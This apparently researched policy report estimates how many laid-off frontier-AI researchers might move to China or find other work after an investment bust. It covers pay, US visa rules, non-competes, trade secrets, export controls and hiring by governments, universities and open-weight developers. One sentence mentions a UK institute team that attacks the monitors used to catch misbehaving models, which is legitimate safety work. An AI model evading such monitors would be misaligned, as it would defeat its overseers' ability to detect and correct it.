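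### Pay

American companies generally pay more, but InfoCom reports that top researchers in China now earn more than their counterparts in Silicon Valley once income tax and living costs are taken into account. That may be true of the few dozen people that several companies are competing to hire, but it is weak evidence of how pay compares for everyone else.

A lower offer better indicates what a typical displaced researcher might expect. The Business Times reported that a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said leading Chinese technology companies were offering technical management jobs at 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (about $280,000 to $420,000). Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $1.3 million per employee at an annual rate, of which about $450,000 was cash. The top of the Chinese range is therefore close to Anthropic's average cash cost per employee,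 but less than a third of its total cost per employee.

An investment bust would first reduce the value of the shares, and a laid-off researcher would stop receiving new ones. The researcher would then compare a Chinese offer with the best remaining Western one. If that were a $350,000 job at a bank, most of the financial reason to stay in America would be gone. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies have also begun giving engineers shares to retain them, though recruits might not value these highly after the autumn's falls in Chinese technology stocks.

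Cost alone would not prevent Chinese companies from hiring on a large scale. Paying 315 people 3 million yuan each would cost about $130 million a year. One recruiter thinks about a dozen companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. Split among them, the cost would be roughly $11 million each, which is small compared with the cost of chips.

A more likely constraint is that Chinese companies have plenty of local candidates. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, had a degree from outside China. DeepSeek evidently doesn't depend on people with foreign experience, though it does hire some, including Pan Zizheng, who joined in 2023 instead of staying at Nvidia. A mid-level engineer from San Francisco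 who wanted an American salary would have to offer something that a cheaper graduate of Peking University could not. Recent work on a frontier model might be enough, if the engineer was free to use what they had learned.

Pay is also only part of the decision. Ma told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that researchers care about meaningful work and the best working conditions as well as pay, according to The Business Times. Early-career researchers who had moved back from America, or between the two countries, complained to The Economist of fierce competition and long hours in China, but thought good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these.

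Mint reported that Jeff Li left a job at Microsoft in 2021 and moved to Beijing, partly because he found his career in America confining and worried about his visa whenever he travelled. His friends who stayed have since bought houses and obtained permanent residence, so they would be harder to persuade to move now than Li was then, even if they lost their jobs. The researchers most likely to go are probably recent arrivals who have not yet settled in America, and a Chinese employer might value them less than their older colleagues.

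### Researchers from other countries

The other 1,950 people in the example would add very little to the total. About 97% of the authors working in China took their first degree there, according to Hindustan Times. So roughly 100 to 130 people in the sample took their first degree elsewhere and now work in China, and some of them must be Chinese citizens who went abroad for college. They are fewer than 3% of the traced authors with a first degree from outside China. By contrast, about two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree in another country.

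China has been trying to change this. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, The Straits Times reports, but IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the results as disappointing. Language is probably part of the reason. Sheehan and Zhuang note that China attracts Chinese researchers partly because they can do frontier work there without operating in a second language. For a Canadian or an Indian, moving to China would usually mean working in a foreign language. Foreign researchers would also have fewer relatives and old classmates there to help them settle. They may also be deterred by reports, mentioned by Báo Mới, that the authorities have restricted the travel of some Chinese AI researchers and their families.

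Prestige might eventually draw more researchers to China. The investor Kevin Xu thinks a job at DeepSeek can now do as much for a career as one at OpenAI, according to Báo Mới. But even if 3% of the 1,950 moved to China now, that would be fewer than 60 people, and 3% is more than the share who have moved there over their whole careers. In the first year after a layoff, the number would more likely be fewer than ten.

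Some researchers could join a Chinese company without moving to China. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, and its recruiters at NeurIPS spoke to candidates in English and Chinese, according to KrASIA. A laid-off researcher who has a mortgage in California and speaks no Chinese could more easily take a job at one of those offices than in Beijing. If Chinese companies kept hiring in America during a bust, more people could join them than move to China.

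## How visas, contracts and secrecy laws push or hold researchers

A foreign researcher who joined ByteDance in San Jose instead of Beijing would still need permission to live in California. For many, that permission depends on having a job. After a layoff, American law gives them a few weeks to find a new employer or leave, but it does little to stop them from joining a foreign competitor once they have left. The restrictions that exist apply mostly to documents and specific secrets.

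### Sixty days to find a sponsor

The H-1B is a temporary visa for jobs that normally require a degree in a specific field. An employer petitions for the worker, who can usually hold the status for up to six years. Suppose a lab lays off an H-1B researcher whose last paid day is 1 December 2026. Under the federal regulation 8 CFR 214.1(l)(2), which OMB.report reproduces, she may stay for up to 60 consecutive days, or until her authorised period ends if that comes sooner. Employment usually ends on the last day for which the employer pays wages, and the count starts the next day, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. She therefore has until 30 January 2027. She can look for work during that time but can't work, according to Business Standard's *H-1B shock?*.

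Paid notice can give her longer. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and technology companies often keep people on the payroll for those weeks without asking them to work. A lab that had run out of cash might be unable to keep paying them.

Her new sponsor can be any employer in the United States with a qualifying job, including a bank, a university or the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. She can start as soon as the new employer has properly filed its petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), according to the agency's guidance in Fredrikson's *USCIS Publishes FAQs on H-1B Nonimmigrant Status*. She doesn't have to wait for approval or, in most cases, enter the annual visa lottery again. Before filing, the employer must have the Labor Department certify the wage and working conditions, which takes about a week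 and leaves her roughly seven weeks to find a job and agree terms. A well-known pretraining researcher could probably do that in a week, but a mid-level engineer might run out of time if several labs had made cuts in the same month.

She could also start a company. Since January 2025, companies have been able to sponsor founders who control them, although USCIS limits the first approval to 18 months. The company would need enough money to pay her properly, which is hard to raise in an investment bust.

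People who ran out of time to find a new job used to apply for visitor status, keep looking, and change back to H-1B status when they found work. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) warned that laid-off workers might "wrongly assume" they had to leave within 60 days. The agency archived that page in spring 2026. Lawyers have reported more denials of these applications since early that year, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS archives website regarding options for nonimmigrant workers following termination of employment* (2026).

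### The $100,000 fee and the proposed rules

In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation adding $100,000 to the cost of some new H-1B petitions. The fee applies mainly to petitions for people abroad who have no valid H-1B visa, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*. It wouldn't affect a researcher who found a job in time, because USCIS guidance quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) exempts changes and extensions granted to people already in the country.

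Employers aren't currently paying the $100,000 H-1B fee. A Massachusetts court struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax, although a Washington court had upheld it six months earlier (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). Trump extended the fee to September 2027 anyway. A California court then blocked it on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that USCIS has begun approving petitions without the payment but will collect it if the government wins its appeals.

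A separate proposal could make the fee apply to laid-off researchers. On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period, according to National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants*. Public comment closed on 10 November, and the grace period remains in force until DHS publishes a final rule. Under the proposal, a worker with no other legal basis for staying would have to leave as soon as the job ended. Business Standard reports that USCIS could still forgive a lapse in status in individual cases.

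If DHS adopted the rule and the courts revived the fee, an American company might have to petition for the researcher after she had left the country and pay $100,000. A rich lab would pay that for someone it badly wanted, since the fee is small next to what it spends on each employee, but a start-up probably wouldn't. Her next employer would therefore be less likely to be American.

Recent graduates are in a weaker position. Many work under Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students take jobs after their degrees. They can be unemployed for 90 days in total, or 150 with the extension for science graduates. To stay longer, most need a first H-1B under the annual cap. DHS has proposed charging $103,265 for each of those petitions, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026). McKenzie, of the American Institute of Physics, reports that universities and government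 or non-profit research organisations would be exempt. DHS also wants universities to pay $70,000 each time they recommend a student for practical training, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Neither charge is in force. Both would affect recent arrivals, who are probably the group most willing to move.

### Permanent residents and people in the queue

A permanent resident, or green-card holder, has no deadline to find a new job after a layoff. She can work in another field or not work at all. But she could lose her green card by leaving the country. If she spends more than a year in China without first getting a re-entry permit, border officials may conclude that she has abandoned her American residence. The rules for permanent residents therefore support the absorption view.

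Getting a green card is harder when employers are making cuts. Most employers must first show the Labor Department that no suitable American worker is available. An employer that has laid off people in a similar job at the same site within the past 180 days must currently notify them and consider them for the job. A proposal of 17 November 2026 would instead bar such an employer from applying for two years, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). The law firm expects a final rule in summer 2027. If the proposal took effect, most surviving labs would be barred in a general bust, because most would have laid people off.

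On 8 October the government suspended green-card applications from eight companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, alleging that they relied on foreign workers while cutting American jobs, Legal 500 reports. Microsoft can still hire H-1B workers, but many of those workers must make progress towards a green card to stay beyond six years. Trump has also told officials to consider an employer's layoffs of American workers when they decide on its H-1B petitions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. The absorption view relies on companies like Microsoft to hire researchers the labs lay off, but even companies with the money to hire them may be unable to offer foreign researchers a secure long-term stay.

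Someone who has to leave the United States can go to many places besides China. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, and the program reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. The response showed clear demand for a nearby, English-speaking alternative, though many applicants may have wanted the permit only as a backup.

### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

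A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 this has extended to clauses signed in other states. OpenAI therefore could not use one to stop a laid-off researcher from joining Anthropic or DeepSeek the next day.

Evidence from Michigan suggests that non-compete clauses keep some inventors in their jobs and drive others out of state. In 1985 the state repealed its ban on these clauses, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan with those in other states that did not enforce non-competes, and found that job changes in Michigan fell by about 8%. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming (2015) then found that inventors had moved from Michigan to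 states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the effect was strongest among those whose work was most influential.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some researchers and up to a year for senior ones, and kept paying them during that time. British employers can also put people on "garden leave", where they serve out their notice at home on full pay.

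Both arrangements work well for a rich company that wants to stop someone joining a competitor. They suit a company in trouble much less, because paying people to stay idle would defeat the purpose of a layoff. If a lab collapsed and dismissed staff without the notice it owed them, an English rule from 1909 would generally release them from their non-competes as well. The clauses would therefore be weakest when a lab closed, which is also when a rival could most easily hire a whole team.

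Non-compete clauses can also drive out researchers whom the government wants to keep in the country. A foreign researcher on a British Skilled Worker visa normally has about 60 days to find a new sponsor once the Home Office cuts short her permission to stay. If a clause barred her from British AI companies for six months after her job ended, she would need a job in another field or another country. If she moved to Beijing, her former employer would find it very difficult to enforce the clause.

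### What an employer can own

In American law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it. A lab's training code easily qualifies. The exact mixture of data used to train an unreleased model probably does too, whether a researcher copies it onto a memory stick or remembers it. A record of failed experiments can also qualify, because it would save a competitor the cost of repeating them.

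An employer can't own a person's general skill. The ability to write fast code for AI chips, or to look at an error curve and suspect bad data, belongs to the researcher even if the lab paid for the practice. English courts made a similar distinction in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), which separated trade secrets from knowledge that becomes part of an employee's own skill. It is common knowledge that large models need careful data filtering, while a particular filter with its tuned settings may be a trade secret. Knowledge between these extremes is hard to classify, such as an experienced researcher's hunch about which kind of filter will work.

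In trade secret disputes over hiring, courts look mostly at conduct. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not bar someone from a job merely because of what that person knows, without evidence of a threat to misuse it. California's courts likewise reject the argument that an employee will "inevitably" disclose secrets in a similar job. Axios counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI. Apple has little basis for objecting to the hiring itself, so its lawsuit is about how OpenAI allegedly extracted information from candidates.

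A court can temporarily bar a researcher accused of copying files from similar work at a rival, even in California, which does not enforce employee non-competes. In 2025 the AI company xAI accused an engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, and the penalties are heavier when the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Prosecutors showed that he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs. Meanwhile, he was discussing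 a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, and each theft count a maximum of ten.

Ding's conviction should deter people from taking files, but he was a Google employee with access to its network, and he left evidence. A laid-off researcher usually loses access within hours. If she later told colleagues in Hangzhou which of two training methods had failed, her old lab would struggle to find out, let alone prove it. A bankrupt lab might have no one left to bring a lawsuit, though whoever bought its assets could.

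### When export rules apply to people

Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing or describing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company may need a licence before a Chinese citizen on an H-1B can see the detailed design of an advanced AI chip. Permanent residents and published research are exempt.

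Export controls cover hardware better than knowledge of how to train models. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the parameters of the most capable closed models to the export control list. In May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Even that rule would not have covered a researcher's general understanding of how to produce those parameters.

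The United States has gone further with chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if the equipment and materials contained nothing American. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who now risked prosecution if they kept doing such work without a licence.

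Some of them changed nationality instead. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, but the company's annual report listed him as Chinese by 2025. The US government later narrowed the rule to exempt Americans working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries, because it had disrupted ordinary business at firms the government did not mean to restrict.

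A similar rule for frontier AI could stop an American citizen or green-card holder from training models for DeepSeek, but it would miss many of the people most likely to go. An H-1B researcher who loses her job, has to leave the country under immigration law and moves to Shanghai stops being a US person when she leaves, so the rule would no longer apply to her.

### Does pressure keep people or drive them away?

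The best evidence on government pressure concerns academics. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted university scientists for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. Several cases collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, against whom prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022. The department ended the programme a month later.

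For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues conducted a survey between December 2021 and March 2022 of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to do research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many of those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

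The study also used the affiliations on millions of papers to track where scientists of Chinese descent went. About 900 left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. The prosecutions probably increased departures, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Departures accelerated after 2018, but they were already rising before the China Initiative began, Chinese universities were improving throughout, and the pandemic affected the last two years. The number of Chinese-born scientists in America had also grown, which would raise the count of departures even if the rate stayed the same.

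*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, compared the CVs of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of other students as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. In both cases, they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

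Pressure therefore seems to have affected mainly people who had not yet settled in America. That fits the Carnegie follow-up, which found that few leading Chinese-origin researchers had left American institutions by 2025. A layoff, however, would remove one of their main reasons for staying.

Visa limits can also lead employers to move jobs abroad along with the workers. Glennon studied how American multinationals responded when the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and when later visa lotteries turned some employers away at random. Companies that depended more on H-1B workers hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China, and the effect was concentrated in research-intensive companies. On average, companies added fewer than one worker abroad for every two visas they lost, but the most globalised companies added about nine for every ten.

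So if a researcher lost her visa in a bust, Google or Microsoft might keep her by employing her in Toronto or London, and her knowledge would stay with an American company. But Glennon studied companies that wanted to hire and couldn't get visas, while a lab that is cutting staff has no vacancy to move abroad. Only firms still hiring could offer this, and start-ups without foreign offices would find it hard.

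### China's exit restrictions

China can also stop people from leaving. InfoCom reports that it has adopted rules that let it bar citizens who break its export controls from travelling abroad for months or years if their actions threaten industrial or technological security. Its counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they think those citizens might endanger national security once abroad. Employers can also restrict travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

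A foreign passport does not always protect its holder from being barred from leaving China. In July 2025 Chinese authorities stopped Chenyue Mao, a Shanghai-born American citizen and banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving the country in connection with a criminal case. Her case did not involve AI, but a naturalised American considering a job in Beijing might well take it into account.

No one has measured how many researchers these restrictions deter. They probably matter little to someone who already intends to settle in China, but a good deal to someone who wants to try it for two years while a spouse and children stay in California. Officials would have more reason to restrict a returnee's travel as her work became more valuable, so the risk is greatest for the senior people whom Chinese companies most want. A green-card holder would also risk losing her American residence. If she thought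 she might be unable to leave China later, or to live in America again, she would be more inclined to take a job in the United States, even a dull one at a New York bank.

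## How many governments, universities and open-weight developers could hire

Laid-off researchers who want to stay in the West could look beyond American technology companies to governments, universities and open-weight developers. These employers would all like people from frontier labs, and some do not depend on AI investors for money. But most have few openings, and they usually offer far less pay and computing power than a frontier lab.

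### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release and studies how to make them safer. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. In October the government announced another £120 million for it but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spread this over three years and kept its current ratio of budget to technical staff, it could hire about 60 more. The government announced the money while AI shares were falling, so it does not seem to have tied the institute's budget to how well the industry is doing.

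The AI Security Institute (AISI) closed its *Control Red Team* job advertisement in September. The team attacks the monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 (roughly $87,000 to $194,000), plus a generous pension. The top salary is less than half of what Anthropic spends in cash on an average employee. AISI particularly wants people who know how frontier labs run their models internally, so the job would suit a laid-off evaluator or alignment researcher. A pretraining researcher would find less to do, because AISI does not train frontier models.

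The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, though some roles require security vetting. The lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. In June, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a two-year post that paid about £45,000 to £51,000 and required eligibility for the highest level. A Canadian who joined Google DeepMind in London in 2023 could take many of AISI's jobs but would probably not qualify for the Turing post.

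The American equivalent is smaller and less stable. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year. It has lost staff and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, offered between $120,579 and $195,200 for an evaluation post at the center (NIST, 2025). In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that people with the skills it needs could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Layoffs would make these people easier to recruit, and the budget would then be the main limit on hiring.

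The administration has requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year, or roughly $450,000 including contracts, computing and other overheads. On those figures, the extra $17 million would pay for fewer than 40 people. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million, which would pay for about 160 more people than it can afford now. Even that budget would include less than $6 million a year for computing, an amount Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about two and a half hours. Evaluating a model takes far less computing than training one, but a researcher used to large experiments would still notice having less of it.

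Federal agencies normally hire only American citizens, which rules out most visa holders, though NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as another way in. Politics could also put people off, especially researchers laid off by Anthropic, who might doubt that a government job would last. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Lab experience alone doesn't disqualify candidates, since CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

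The US government's Tech Force programme is larger, with a target of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms at around $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Recruits mostly modernise agencies' software, so the programme could employ some infrastructure engineers but would offer little frontier research.

### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy has far more staff and computing power. Its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, according to ExecutiveGov. One of the department's 17 laboratories, Argonne, is to host Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips (Argonne National Laboratory). The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists two smaller machines, Lux and Equinox, with about 10,000 chips each. A tenth of Solstice would give a team of 100 AI researchers 100 chips each, which hardly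 any university could match.

The laboratories have less money for new staff. The Genesis Mission started without additional funding, according to Lockwood. President Trump's 2027 budget requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the mission, but the House of Representatives has signalled that it will not provide the money, according to IFP. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also had to rebut reports that he is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

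Other agencies have promised more than $5 billion between them to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The money covers 33 scientific and engineering challenges, from weapons components to space data, and much of it will presumably go to existing teams. The most obvious openings are for younger people. In October the Energy Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Many of the people laid off by a frontier lab would be too senior for either.

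A bust could also delay the machines. Oracle, a partner in Solstice, has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and its lenders might want it to build more slowly.

Citizenship also limits whom the laboratories can hire. They employ many foreigners on unclassified science, but few can get the clearance that classified work requires. Since 2025, a federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they have a waiver. The law excludes many of the people whose departure for China would most worry the US government.

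### Europe, Abu Dhabi and Singapore

The European Commission launched Choose Europe in May 2025, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract scientists in all subjects. It mainly funds grants that researchers of any nationality can hold at a European university or institute. A leading scientist can apply to the European Research Council (ERC) for up to €2.5 million over five years, plus up to €2 million for the cost of moving to Europe. If the whole €500 million went to grants at the €4.5 million maximum, it would support about 110 people, a fraction of them AI researchers. Successful applicants can use European public supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. But the ERC usually takes most of a year to choose winners, which is too slow for someone with a visa deadline.

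Abu Dhabi can hire faster. Its government founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and the university's Institute of Foundation Models trains language models and publishes their parameters. The institute opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, so a researcher could work for it without leaving California. Oil funds most of the emirate's spending, which partly protects the university from a collapse in AI investment, although the Abu Dhabi state investment company MGX holds shares in OpenAI. Importing advanced American chips requires the US government's permission, so computing power in the Gulf depends partly on diplomacy.

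Singapore announced in January 2026 that it would spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030. That is about $155 million a year over five years, enough for some 150 researchers if each cost $1 million in pay and computing. Much of the money will go to people already there, but Singapore's universities are also hiring successfully. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions by number of leading AI researchers, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th in 2022 to 13th in 2025, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. A researcher from China who had to leave America could work in Singapore in English, a few hours' flight from home.

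### Universities

Many leading researchers already work in universities, including 40 of the 100 in the Carnegie follow-up. But the pay cut would be severe for anyone whose shares have not already made them rich. American computer-science departments commonly pay new assistant professors about $110,000 to $160,000 for nine months, and research grants can add summer pay. Postdoctoral researchers often earn less than $100,000.

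Computing power may be a bigger obstacle. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that the largest industry models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as the largest academic ones. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and many had only a handful of chips for a project. The sample was small, and people with too few chips had more reason to answer. Even in a well-equipped department, a pretraining researcher could not repeat the experiments she ran at OpenAI, though she could study small models or analyse large ones that others had trained and released.

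Few AI researchers have moved from industry to universities. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, the share of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada who came from industry fell from 13% in 2019 to 7% in 2022. One of the best-known exceptions is He Kaiming, the researcher behind ResNet, who left Meta for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. The share was low partly because industry was so attractive during the boom. In a bust, many more people would apply, but departments would have roughly the same number of posts. American and Canadian universities hire several hundred tenure-track computing faculty a year across all specialisms, so even if industry's share tripled, they would probably hire well under 200 people a year from industry.

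Academic hiring is also slow. Most American departments advertise in the autumn, interview in late winter and want people to start in August or September. A researcher laid off on 1 December 2026 could still meet some application deadlines and start about nine months later. Someone laid off in February 2027 might have to wait until August 2028. An H-1B holder has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A postdoctoral or staff research post can be quicker to get, because one professor with a grant can often make the decision. Universities can also sponsor an H-1B without the annual lottery.

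Professors may not have the grant money to hire. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, received about $8.8 billion for 2026, but Trump requested $4.0 billion for 2027, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Congress may not agree to a cut that large, but in July Kratsios said that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Rich universities also rely on endowments, which a market crash would shrink. Harvard's endowment lost 27% in the year to June 2009, and the university froze salaries and slowed faculty hiring in response.

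British universities have firmer prospects for hiring. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government. That is £400 million a year, about six times AISI's annual budget, though it also pays for computers, students and work with companies. British academic salaries are lower than American ones, so the same money would fund more researchers, but the jobs would attract fewer people from San Francisco.

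### Open-weight developers

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and their demand for researchers is part of the Chinese total. Other open-weight developers include public projects, start-ups funded by investors, and large companies that fund open models with revenue from their other businesses. A bust would affect these groups very differently.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Scale of funding | Likely effect of a bust |
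|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Seattle | NSF, Nvidia, Paul Allen's estate | $152 million over five years from 2025 | Public share survives if Congress pays; Nvidia's less certain |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public universities and supercomputing centre | About 20 million francs over four years, plus computing time | Small |
| Mistral, Paris | Investors, lenders, customers | €1.7 billion in shares (2025), $830 million in debt (2026) | Harder to raise or borrow more |
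| Reflection AI, New York | Venture investors, Nvidia | $2 billion (2025) | Could run out of money if the next round failed |
| Nvidia | Chip sales | $26 billion planned over five years | Falling sales would put the plan at risk |
| Meta | Advertising | About $200 billion in revenue (2025) | Could continue, if shareholders agreed |

Public projects are the safest and usually the smallest. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The initiative behind it has more than 800 researchers and over 20 million chip-hours a year, or fewer than three continuously running chips per researcher. A small core team gets many more during a training run. Laid-off pretraining researchers could be very useful to such a team, but it would need only a few.

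Venture-funded firms can keep hiring as long as they have cash. Reflection, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had about 60 employees when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. A firm that closed a large round just before a crash could recruit people it could not have afforded a year earlier, but its investors might prefer it to save the money because the next round could be impossible to raise. Mistral is less vulnerable than Reflection because it has paying customers in European business and government, but it borrowed to buy chips and has to repay its lenders even if demand doesn't grow.

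Nvidia supports more of this work than the table shows. Besides training its own open models, it has invested in Mistral and Reflection and supplies half of Ai2's award. Wired reported in March 2026 that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, or $5.2 billion a year, about 170 times the annual value of the Ai2 award. Nvidia wants developers to have good open models because those models run on its chips. It has large reserves and could keep funding this work through a bad year, but the frontier labs are among the biggest users of its products. If they cut spending sharply, several open-weight developers could lose a backer just as experienced researchers became available.

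Meta's advertising income gives it more protection. But a researcher who joined Meta to work on open models might not get to do so. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release. The job would not be secure either, given the cuts Meta announced in April.

### What the Ai2 award could pay for

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models with their data and training code. Ai2 (2025) announced a five-year, $152 million award to build open models for science, a large award by public standards. NSF confirms that it is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The total is about $30 million a year, which would support about 30 researchers if pay and computing cost $1 million a year for each.

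But not all of the money can pay salaries. GeekWire describes the total as "funding and infrastructure", and in 2026 Ai2 announced that it was bringing new Nvidia systems online under the award. If Nvidia's share is mostly equipment, only NSF's $15 million a year is left for hiring. With the computing already provided, that would pay for about 43 people at $350,000 each, IFP's figure for a federal technical post.

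Either way, the award supports about 30 to 45 researchers. Ai2 also has to pay its current staff and share the project with several universities, so it would have fewer vacancies than that. Another award of the same size would pay for 1% to 1.5% of 3,000 displaced researchers. Governments and donors would have to fund seven to ten such projects to hire a tenth of them.

### Large companies, finance and start-ups

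AISI's new money, the increase requested for CAISSI and a second award like Ai2's would together create perhaps 130 to 140 posts. Universities, the Gulf and Singapore might bring the total to several hundred in the first year. If 3,000 researchers lost their jobs, most would have to find work with private employers.

Big technology companies could afford to hire all of them. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025, so hiring 3,000 researchers would increase its workforce by 1.3%. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of $1.3 million, 3,000 researchers would cost $3.9 billion a year, or about 3% of the $132 billion profit that Alphabet made in 2025. These companies might also have more chips for research than before. If frontier labs stopped renting capacity from Google and Microsoft, some of it would stand idle, and researchers could use it at little extra cost.

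The same event would hurt the companies' profits, though, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and all three sell computing to the labs. The three companies would probably take the best few hundred researchers, especially whole teams from a failed lab, and be much slower to hire the rest. Some of those hired might work on products like office software instead of frontier models.

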